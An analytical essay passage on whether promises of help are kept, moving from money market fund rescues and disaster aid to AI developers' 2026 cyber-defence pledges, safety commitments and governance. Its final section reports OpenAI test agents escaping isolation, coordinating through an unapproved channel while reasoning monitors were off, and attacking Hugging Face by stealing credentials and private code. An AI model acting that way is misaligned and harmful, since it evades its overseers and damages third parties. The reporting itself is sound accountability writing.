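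Kacperczyk and Schnabl (2011), in *Implicit Guarantees and Risk Taking*, compare the Reserve Primary Fund with Columbia Cash Reserves, a fund of similar size in mid-2007. Reserve's sponsor was an independent company with almost no capital, while Columbia's was Bank of America, which had $57.1 billion of capital. When the crisis made risky loans pay more, Reserve raised their share of its portfolio from nothing to 60 per cent, and the higher returns helped it to triple in size. Columbia took slightly less risk and shrank. After Lehman failed, Bank of America set aside $600 million for its money market funds, about 1 per cent of its capital.

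The same pattern held more widely. Kacperczyk and Schnabl found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of a sponsor's capital raised the chance of support in the week after Lehman's bankruptcy by 12.5 percentage points. Better-capitalised sponsors had run safer funds since August 2007, so they should have had less need to help. This makes it more likely that the difference was due to their capital rather than the size of their losses.

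Their measure of support is imperfect because it relies partly on letters in which the SEC's staff agreed not to object to a rescue. Brady and colleagues found 39 funds that received support without such a letter, and many others that asked for one but then disclosed no support.

McCabe found different predictors of support in the 2007 crisis. Funds were more likely to receive it if they had earned higher returns beforehand or if their sponsors were affiliated with banks. High returns mostly predict need, since they come from riskier loans. Bank affiliation could predict the ability to pay, but it could also predict need, because the banks' funds were more likely to hold the troubled debts. McCabe takes this as a sign that the prospect of a rescue may distort managers' choices (moral hazard). Kacperczyk and Schnabl, however, think that sponsors who expect to pay for a rescue keep their funds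 safer. Both effects may exist. A sponsor can watch its fund's loans every day and dismiss the manager, which is more control than most promisors have over the people they may have to rescue.

Private support also had a limit. After Reserve failed, investors doubted other sponsors too, and within four weeks they withdrew $450 billion, or 21 per cent, from funds that lent to private borrowers. On 19 September the government announced that it would guarantee investors' existing holdings. Many sponsors paid for their rescues in 2009 and 2010, after the guarantee had calmed the market, so the record of 21 out of 22 is partly due to government help. Without that help, it might have been much worse, because the crisis hit many funds at once.

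### Who can punish a refusal, and how soon

In the two cases above, donors delivered about half of what they had promised in public, often with specific figures. Sponsors helped nearly every time, even though their contracts stated that they owed nothing. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because one measures money or doses and the other counts rescues, but the gap is wide enough to rule out the idea that help arrives because it was publicly pledged.

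The recipients differ most in what they can do about a refusal. An investor in a money market fund can withdraw his money the same day, but Haiti had nothing to withdraw from its donors and would need them again after the next disaster however they behaved. The UN office's counts showed everyone which donors were behind, and CEPR credited the office with holding donors to account, but the people reading the counts had little to threaten the donors with.

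Publicity works better on a promisor whose customers can leave. In November 2010, Wells Fargo's management company paid money into several of its funds, although according to its filing none needed the money to keep the $1 price. The company acted because new rules would require funds to publish their exact value, and it expected shareholders to worry about the published values.

A pledge is also less credible when whoever makes it will not need others' trust until much later. Two of the card sponsors, Sears and AT&T, normally sold new securities every three or four months, so a loss of trust would have hurt them almost at once. A government, however, may not need a disaster-stricken country's goodwill for many years. In the hospital example, if the developer did not need the hospitals' trust until the fifth year, that trust would be worth only 4.9 to it today instead of 12, too little to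 persuade it to pay for even an ordinary rescue.

Fund sponsors and donors differ in other ways too, so comparing them can't isolate reputation as the cause. A sponsor that lets a fund fail also loses the fees from that fund, and Brady and colleagues add that it may lose sales of its other products and face lawsuits. Much of this belongs in S and T, and donors seldom risk anything comparable.

Brady and colleagues suggest one further motive, which is that sponsors underestimate the cost at the start and then continue because each extra payment looks worthwhile. The developer, for example, could begin a rescue that it expects to cost 10 because its stake and future trust are together worth 16. After spending the 10, it discovers that it must spend another 10 to finish. If stopping would lose it the 16, it will pay, and the rescue will have cost 20, which it would have refused at the outset.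 A hospital that gets engineers to start work early is therefore more likely to have the repair completed.

Ability to pay distinguishes sponsors from one another better than it distinguishes sponsors from donors. When The Nation's *Haiti: Where's the Money?* appeared, France had delivered less than a quarter of the $30 million it had pledged to a reconstruction fund for Haiti, though it could plainly have afforded the rest. Reserve's managers had strong reasons to save their fund but didn't have the money. The helping condition assumes that the promisor can cover C when the crisis comes, so a hospital should consider the developer's cash and spare engineers as well as its record.

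## What AI developers have promised to do in a crisis

Companies that build the most capable AI models now promise help too, mostly against cyberattacks. Their newest models are good at finding flaws in software. An attacker could use these flaws to break into a hospital or a water plant, but a defender with such a model could find and repair them first. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered selected defenders access to model abilities that they withhold from the public. These offers resemble the developer's pledge to the hospital network, but none of the main announcements includes a promise to send engineers or open up a model whenever an attack disables somebody's systems.

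### What companies should do and what one company will do

OpenAI's open letter of 27 August 2026, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* reported that nearly 130 organisations had signed it, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. A week later, OpenAI put the number at more than 150.

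The letter assigns tasks to governments, security companies, organisations in general and frontier AI developers. The developers' tasks are to "provide responsible model access, significant funding, training, and hands-on support", above all to defenders of critical infrastructure who lack resources, to pay for authorised testing, and to share tools and threat assessments.

The letter recommends that frontier developers, as a class, fund defenders. Anthropic signed it but did not say how much it would give, or to whom. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* pointed out that the letter's signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. A hospital that received nothing after an attack could quote the letter to any of them, but it could not show that a particular company had broken its word.

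Axios also reported the signatories as saying that developers should give defenders their most capable models "during major cyber incidents". That phrase would come close to specifying when developers should help in a crisis, but it does not appear in the text on OpenAI's website two days later. In that text, the signatories ask governments to coordinate incident response and recovery. In the part on frontier developers, they mention response and recovery only as reasons to share tools, playbooks and threat assessments. Axios may have seen an earlier draft or paraphrased loosely. Either way, the published letter is not an offer to give hospitals access to models in an emergency.

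OpenAI added three commitments of its own, according to SecurityWeek. It would help public bodies, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure pay for access to the cyber models in Daybreak, its programme for verified defenders. It would let companies work with authorised partners to test their defences with its models and report weaknesses privately. It would also keep publishing security tools and findings. SecurityWeek's summary gives no sum or end date for any of these commitments.

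On 3 September 2026, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. It aimed to use it all within six months, by about early March 2027. It would start in the United States and give priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

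Anthropic had made a more detailed promise five months earlier. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced up to $100 million in usage credits for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company did not plan to make generally available. The first recipients included Apple, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

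The vaguest of the texts is the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), which Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued on 2 December. The companies support American government guidance to switch quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers that could break the methods now in common use. They add that they "are working to support organizations and governments" in making the switch, but they name no amount, date or particular recipient. The quoted words describe work already under way, so a company could stop that work a month later without contradicting them.

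### Warnings between rivals

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which AI developers share information, rather than money or models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to make sharing information easier. According to its public description, the agreement covers ways to bypass a model's safeguards, threats to the companies' systems, and newly discovered capabilities that could cause serious harm.

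The public description of the agreement includes no duty to lend engineers, computing power or money to a member in crisis. Hospitals and utilities are not parties to the agreement, so they benefit only indirectly, for instance when a developer learns of a flaw from a competitor and fixes it.

Members may still share information fairly readily. A warning is easy to send, and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, so each member has a reason to want the exchange to continue. The main drawback is that a warning can reveal the sender's weakness to a competitor.

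### The terms compared

| Question | Open letter, 27 August | OpenAI's own commitments, August | Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, 3 September | Project Glasswing, from 7 April | Joint statement, 2 December | Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises? | Nobody; the signatories recommend | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Eight companies, in general terms | Member companies |
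| To whom? | Defenders, especially those short of resources | Public bodies, nonprofits, open-source maintainers, infrastructure operators | Much the same groups, plus smaller banks | Selected organisations with critical software | "Organizations and governments" | One another |
| What triggers help? | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Nothing; defenders can ask now | Nothing; Anthropic admits members | Nothing specified | Learning of a flaw, threat or dangerous capability |
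| How much? | "Significant funding" | No sum reported | $1 billion | Up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in cash | Not stated | Information only |
| For how long? | Not stated | Not stated | Target of six months | A "research preview" with no end date | Not stated | Not public |
| Who decides? | Each company | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic, within limits set by the US government | Each company | Not public |
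| Is delivery reported? | No requirement | No report promised | No report promised, though OpenAI publishes examples | One report promised within 90 days | No requirement | Not public |

Only the Forum's agreement has anything like a trigger, which leads to a warning. None of these texts gives an independent party the power to declare a crisis or to judge whether a company has kept its promises.

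### Help before an attack and help during one

Nearly all the promised help is for prevention. OpenAI says defenders can use Daybreak to review old code, analyse suspicious activity, find and rank vulnerabilities, and develop and test fixes. Analysing suspicious activity could help during an attack, but the other tasks should be finished beforehand.

Prevention can be worth as much to a recipient as a promise of rescue. Suppose a search with one of these models, and the repairs that followed, cut the hospital network's yearly risk of an ordinary crisis from 0.2 to 0.1. Without a backup, its average yearly loss would fall from 4 to 2. A pledge of rescue that the developer kept half the time would reduce the loss by the same amount.

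Help given in advance is also more credible, because the recipient can see whether it has arrived, and the developer doesn't have to still want to help later, when helping has become more burdensome. But if an attacker gets into the network anyway, the developer still hasn't promised to do anything about it.

OpenAI has helped after an attack at least once. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical assistance. OpenAI reports that teams used this support to check their code and settings and to develop patches while the water systems kept running. This is the closest real parallel to the rescue in the hospital example, but even the full $1 million is only a tenth of what an ordinary rescue costs in that example. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if the cost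 were high.

On 23 September OpenAI announced that it would offer Ukraine's government access to Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospital systems and the energy sector. Preparing for attacks and responding to them are hard to separate there, because a flaw that Ukrainian engineers repair today may be one that an attacker is already using elsewhere in the country.

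Public hospitals in the United States may also be able to get help through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which they can join and which already offers thousands of public bodies help in responding to incidents. OpenAI's September pledge includes a pilot with the centre that gives defenders Daybreak access, training and hands-on assistance. The pilot focuses on checking findings and coordinating repairs, and OpenAI has not said how many organisations will take part at first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026).

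Operators of critical infrastructure need people to act on an AI model's findings, as well as access to the model. Many need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). A small water utility may learn of fifty weaknesses in a day but have only one engineer who knows which pumps can be safely switched off for repairs.

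### What $1 billion of access is worth

Help Net Security describes the $1 billion as credit toward OpenAI's own products. OpenAI describes it in two ways. In one passage, the sum covers access, training, technical support and partnerships, though the announcement doesn't show how it is split among the four. In another, it is "$1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access".

"Subsidised" could mean very different amounts of help. Suppose utilities use $1 billion worth of Daybreak at OpenAI's standard prices. If the credits are free, the utilities pay nothing. If OpenAI charges half price and counts the full value of what they use towards its $1 billion target, they pay $500 million. If it charges half price and counts only the discount, they must use $2 billion worth and pay $1 billion for OpenAI to reach the target.

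A week after its $1 billion pledge, OpenAI announced in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) that every verified American government body could get 50 per cent off Daybreak Blue, the tier for common defensive work with its mainline models. Government bodies can also request Daybreak Red, which has specialised models for more sensitive work, but at the standard commercial price. OpenAI says the offer builds on the pledge but doesn't say whether the discounts count towards it.

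The pledge also costs OpenAI less than its headline figure. The cost of running the models is not public, but suppose it is 30 cents for every dollar of the standard price. Giving away $1 billion of access would cost OpenAI $300 million. A half-price sale would bring in 50 cents and cost 30, so OpenAI would make money on any customer that would not otherwise have bought. The pledge would cost more if computing capacity were scarce, because OpenAI would lose what other customers would have paid for that capacity.

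The low cost of the credits makes it easier for OpenAI to keep its promise, but recipients can't spend them like cash. A utility can't use them to hire an engineer, replace an old controller or buy a competitor's model. Anthropic's April announcement included both credits and cash, with credits making up about 96 per cent of the $104 million. The foundations that received the other $4 million can spend it on whatever their maintainers most need.

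The seller also controls how much work a dollar of credit will buy. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. For use after the credits ran out, Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens, which the user sends, and $125 per million output tokens, which the model produces. At those prices, $100 million in credits pays for 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. If Anthropic doubled its prices, the same credits would pay for half as much work.

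OpenAI's $1 billion would also have to cover many organisations. The United States alone has roughly 50,000 community water systems. Dividing the whole sum equally among them would give each $20,000 of access and leave nothing for the power companies, banks and local governments.

It isn't clear what would count as breaking this pledge. If utilities had used only $300 million worth by March 2027, OpenAI could say that the rest was available but nobody asked for it. The utilities might answer that they had no staff to use it, or that OpenAI approved them too slowly. Haiti's donors gave similar explanations for paying late, and it was impossible to tell from the totals who was right.

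### Who can grant access, and who can cut it off

Both companies choose whom they help. OpenAI verifies defenders before admitting them to Daybreak. In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before using the model (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Such checks are reasonable because an intruder in a poorly protected network might gain control of a powerful hacking tool, but they could also exclude some of the organisations that most need help.

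Glasswing members get the model under agreements with Anthropic, so part of the relationship is contractual. Babu reports for Reuters that these agreements included confidentiality terms because partners worried that attackers would target them if their findings became known. Anthropic later loosened the terms so that partners could share important information more widely. Outsiders can't tell whether the agreements oblige Anthropic to keep providing access, or for how long.

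A government can also stop a developer from helping. On 12 June, ten days after the expansion, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to abruptly disable both models for all its customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 more than two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so the original Glasswing members could presumably keep using it.

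For a recipient under attack, the effect would have been the same as a broken promise, however much Anthropic wanted to help. The helping condition assumes that the promisor is free to choose whether to help. A hospital outside the United States that relies on an American model also depends on American export policy, and the developer cannot remove that risk with its reputation or a deposit.

The terms of access have also changed as the programmes have grown. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that security companies would build Mythos 5 into their own products, so that customers could receive a patch or an alert without controlling the model. Anthropic also created a separate fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security. On 6 October it said that Glasswing members would move to one of three tiers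 in a larger verification programme. These changes probably brought help to more defenders, but they also show that a recipient can't assume the arrangement it joined will still exist in a year.

OpenAI's discount for American government bodies is more definite. It is part of an agreement with the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, and runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028, so agencies can budget for it. However, the agreement covers cheaper software and training, not emergency help.

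### What has reached recipients so far

Anthropic reported on Glasswing well before its 90-day deadline. In a 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

Far fewer flaws had been fixed in open-source software, where volunteers often have to make the repairs. Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,094 as real and serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, including some that nobody had checked first, and the maintainers had patched 75.

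Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. The first complaint is somewhat harsh if it refers to flaws that maintainers knew about, since they had repaired about one in seven and many of the reports were recent. Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The second complaint is harder to answer because, although Anthropic has a sound reason to withhold the details of unrepaired flaws, outsiders can't check most of its totals until it publishes them.

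Some evidence from outside Anthropic indicates that Glasswing access arrived. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received it. Babu reports that the US Defense Department's top technology official said the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the government, even while it was trying to stop relying on Anthropic.

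Most of the evidence on Daybreak comes from OpenAI. In an account of its work with governments, OpenAI says that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month to help protect its networks. That is heavy use, but a token count doesn't measure how many weaknesses NATO repaired. OpenAI also says that Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation now uses Daybreak, so the September offer has led to actual access. OpenAI gives no figures for what the ministry has found or fixed.

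According to OpenAI, ENISA used its models to identify four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and fixes for all four are public. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used the models to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that they blocked attacks it had already observed. The models therefore helped against a live threat, although human researchers directed the work and tested the findings.

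OpenAI also cites a November report by ENISA and CERT-EU, the response team for the EU's institutions, on a review of 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers had assessed 88 of the possible flaws that AI models found, and confirmed 95 per cent of those 88 as genuine. This is better evidence than a developer's own count, because the people who judged the findings had no product to sell. However, the review used several models, so the percentage does not measure the accuracy of OpenAI's models alone.

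None of these accounts gives the amount of credit recipients have used. NATO, ENISA and the Polish team also have skilled staff, unlike many of the small utilities and local governments for which OpenAI announced the $1 billion. To judge that pledge, outsiders would need to know how many such organisations applied, how many OpenAI admitted, what they paid and which weaknesses they fixed.

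## How AI developers' earlier voluntary promises have fared

The cyber-defence pledges of 2026 are too recent to show whether AI developers keep their word when doing so requires sacrifice. But the same companies have made voluntary promises since 2018, and several of the older promises have already proved difficult to keep.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

The clearest promise to help a competitor is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race that left no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Simon Willison, a software developer who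 has tracked OpenAI's statements about AGI, found the charter unchanged since at least March 2019.

Unlike most of the 2026 cyber-defence pledges, the promise in OpenAI's charter has a trigger. OpenAI says a typical one "might be" a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. But the charter doesn't specify who would estimate that chance, what "value-aligned" means or what assistance would involve, and it leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI could lend the other project researchers and computing power, or only give it advice. In practice, OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified and how much help to give.

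The promise could be useful long before OpenAI had to keep it. If the leading team trusted OpenAI to stand aside, it could spend an extra six months testing its system without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. It would feel more pressure to keep racing if it doubted the promise.

In March 2026 critics argued that a rival already met the condition, so OpenAI ought to stop competing. They are right only if AGI is more likely than not within two years, another project is closer to it than OpenAI, and that project is careful enough to deserve help. OpenAI could dispute any of these points. Anthropic is perhaps the strongest candidate on safety, but even its record is debatable. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic first of nine developers but gave it only a C+ overall and a D+ for its efforts to prevent threats to humanity's survival. The institute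 is a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI.

Standing aside would also cost OpenAI far more now than in 2018, when it had no commercial subsidiary. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the change, values the OpenAI nonprofit's 26 per cent stake in October 2025 at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. If leaving the race reduced that value by only a tenth, C in the helping condition would be about $50 billion. Leeds found that states were more likely to break alliance promises if their power or institutions had changed since they signed, and OpenAI has changed in both respects.

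### New principles beside the old charter

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles*, a new statement of its guiding principles by its chief executive (Altman, 2026). It does not repeat the promise to stop and assist. In the nearest passage, Altman writes that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is an expectation and does not commit OpenAI to stop competing.

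Altman's general explanation for changing principles is that the future is unpredictable and OpenAI must be ready to revise its positions as it learns. He adds that the company is a much larger force than it was a few years ago. He cites OpenAI's nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as a worry that proved misplaced. He promises to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change, but he never mentions the charter, so a reader can't tell whether he meant to withdraw the promise or just left it out.

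Critics took the omission as a withdrawal. The blogger caput, in *Their principles*, treated the "merge clause" as gone, and index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* called the new position on competition a 180-degree shift. OpenAI has since been more explicit about competition. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". It also proposes shared safety standards. This doesn't strictly contradict the charter, which raised concerns only about the last stage of the race, but it gives a rival little reason to think that OpenAI is preparing to stand aside.

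The charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June, two months after the new principles appeared. OpenAI had agreed to keep it public when it restructured, putting its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state agreed not to object to the restructuring on conditions that included the new company publishing the charter as a description of the principles it would use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain quotes an attorney in the Delaware attorney general's office, which also reviewed the restructuring, as calling the charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

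The coalition concludes that OpenAI has recommitted to stop and assist. But it accepts that the promise would legally bind the company only if the certificate of incorporation included it, which it does not. The California memorandum requires OpenAI to give 21 days' notice of certain changes, but not of edits to the charter. The promise used to have firmer support. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier company, under which the charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

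The memorandum could still make the promise easier to keep, because it requires the company's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. If a decision to stop and assist counted as a safety issue, the directors would have to ignore the $50 billion loss in the example above. However, Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security". The coalition wants the company to confirm the promise in its first annual report and describe any preparations for carrying it out. Divided loyalties are a further difficulty, because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from autumn 2026.

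None of this is a clear breach of the promise. OpenAI would break it by refusing to help a project that met the condition, but OpenAI decides which projects qualify. As long as it accepts no rival as value-aligned, it can leave the charter on its website and keep competing without contradicting it. A rival deciding whether it can safely slow down should still give the promise little weight, because OpenAI's more recent statements omit it and nobody outside the company can invoke it.

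### What sixteen companies told the public

The broadest evidence on voluntary promises comes from eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Fifteen companies signed in 2023, starting in July, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy the model.

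Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, they split the promise to protect model weights into indicators for cybersecurity, detecting insider threats, and limiting staff access. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if the researchers found no such documents. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

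The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Protection of model weights had the lowest average, 17 per cent, because eleven companies scored zero on it.

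A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. A company that guarded its model weights well but disclosed nothing about it would score 0 on three indicators and lose 10 percentage points from its total. The difference between Forum members and other companies may also partly reflect how much they publish.

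High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them make no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Every company reported what its models can do, but businesses would do that anyway to attract customers. The scores therefore don't measure how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour.

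Information sharing is the commitment closest to a promise of help. Nine of the 16 companies documented sharing information with other companies, but only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing it with the government. Both had signed agreements giving a federal institute access to their models. This suggests that companies share more readily when they have a specific arrangement to do so, though companies that wanted to share were also more likely to sign one.

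Wang and colleagues blame part of the uncertainty on the White House, which did not set up a way to monitor the commitments. They recommend that future promises specify what evidence would show they had been fulfilled, and that companies report on each promise, for instance six months after making it.

### Computing power for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. A new team called Superalignment would lead the work. In May 2024 its two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, said that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

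Even a promise of a set percentage left room for argument. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It then owed safety research 20 units over four years, but it could have provided 5 a year or all 20 near the end. If its total supply later grew to 1,000 units, the promised 20 would be 2 per cent of that supply. OpenAI could also say that it still has until July 2027, and that work by other teams counts towards the total. Outsiders can't check any of this unless OpenAI publishes how it divides its computing power. The resignations and Fortune's sources are still good evidence that the team OpenAI had promised to support did not get what it expected.

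### Promises to pause

A promise to stop developing a dangerous model resembles a pledge of help in that the company would sacrifice a lot, mainly for the benefit of others. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures were not adequate for what its models could do. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

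Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful company could leave the world less safe. Companies with weaker protections would keep going and set the pace, while the careful one would fall behind and no longer be able to do useful safety research. The argument is serious, because a pause protects the public much less if a rival releases a similar model a month later. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023 and could have foreseen the problem when it made the promise. By 2026 it had much more business to lose by pausing.

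Anthropic changed its promise openly and before a pause was due, which gave governments and customers a chance to adjust their expectations. OpenAI's silence about its charter gave them no such chance. But anyone counting on Anthropic's pause still lost that protection, because a promise that its maker can rewrite at any time is reliable only while the maker wants to keep it.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms they can all verify. The institute says no company has committed to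 going first. It also reports that the same four companies gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

The institute's letter grades are less useful here than these specific findings. Seven reviewers graded each company using their own weights, so the grades don't measure how many promises a company kept. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates who share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Readers who don't share those concerns can still compare the old and new versions of each company's policy.

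### A missed deadline

OpenAI made a promise with a clearer deadline in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on when a model is safe to develop and release. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI intended to update the framework before any of its models reached the "critical" level of a dangerous ability, because the existing version did not specify the safeguards such a model would need. By September 2026, OpenAI had classed its Astra model as critical for cyberattacks but had not yet updated the framework.

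This is much closer to a breach than anything in the charter's history, and outsiders could spot it because the promise named an event that OpenAI itself had to announce. OpenAI did, however, pause some training and testing as Astra approached the threshold, and said on 18 August that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. The pause shows that OpenAI will accept some delay for safety, at least for a few weeks and straight after a serious incident.

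The nonprofit's safety committee has also used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked to delay model releases and had met no resistance. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the delays lasted or what they cost.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. California can penalize the company for failing to follow it. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. In the older framework, OpenAI promises to stop further development of a model with critical abilities and to work with outside testers. The newer one leaves out the first promise and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. Companies may put no more into an enforceable document than the law requires. Still, a recipient should notice which promises a company will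 make when breaking them carries a penalty. Democracies similarly seem to limit their alliance treaties to what they expect to do.

### An accord and outside assessors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to press reports, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

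An auditor could provide some of the monitoring that the 2023 commitments lacked, if it can see a company's internal records and publish its findings. An auditor that the company chooses, pays and can dismiss would have less reason to report a broken promise. The accord is about how developers supervise themselves, so a hospital or a rival company in trouble could not use it to ask for help.

OpenAI has already acted on a similar promise. In September Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company. On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They will examine how well its models follow human intentions and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. The arrangements include rules for settling disputes and publishing results.

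OpenAI began to keep this promise in about two months. The promise was specific, and keeping it requires a far smaller sacrifice than pausing a major training run or assisting a competitor. It will be harder to keep if the evaluators find something that OpenAI would rather not publish, or recommend delaying a profitable model.

### When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, according to Not For Private Gain. Around 700 of them joined the attack, running code on Hugging Face's servers, stealing internal credentials and copying private code.

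OpenAI had missed several warnings. Its agents had been communicating on an internal message board since 12 May. On 27 June the staff handling the problem linked suspicious activity to the cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its evaluations three days later. The monitors that read the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble were not running on these tests.

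The attack happened over the weekend of 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. OpenAI worked that out on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It later released much of the detail that its critics now cite against it, and in September it disclosed several other incidents. OpenAI was fairly quick to admit what had happened once it knew, but it failed to notice sooner.

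This episode is only indirect evidence about promises of help. OpenAI had caused the damage, so it faced legal claims and public anger whatever it had promised. Its conduct is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a stranger whose emergency was somebody else's fault. Investigations have since added to the pressure. California's attorney general is looking into the incident, and on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

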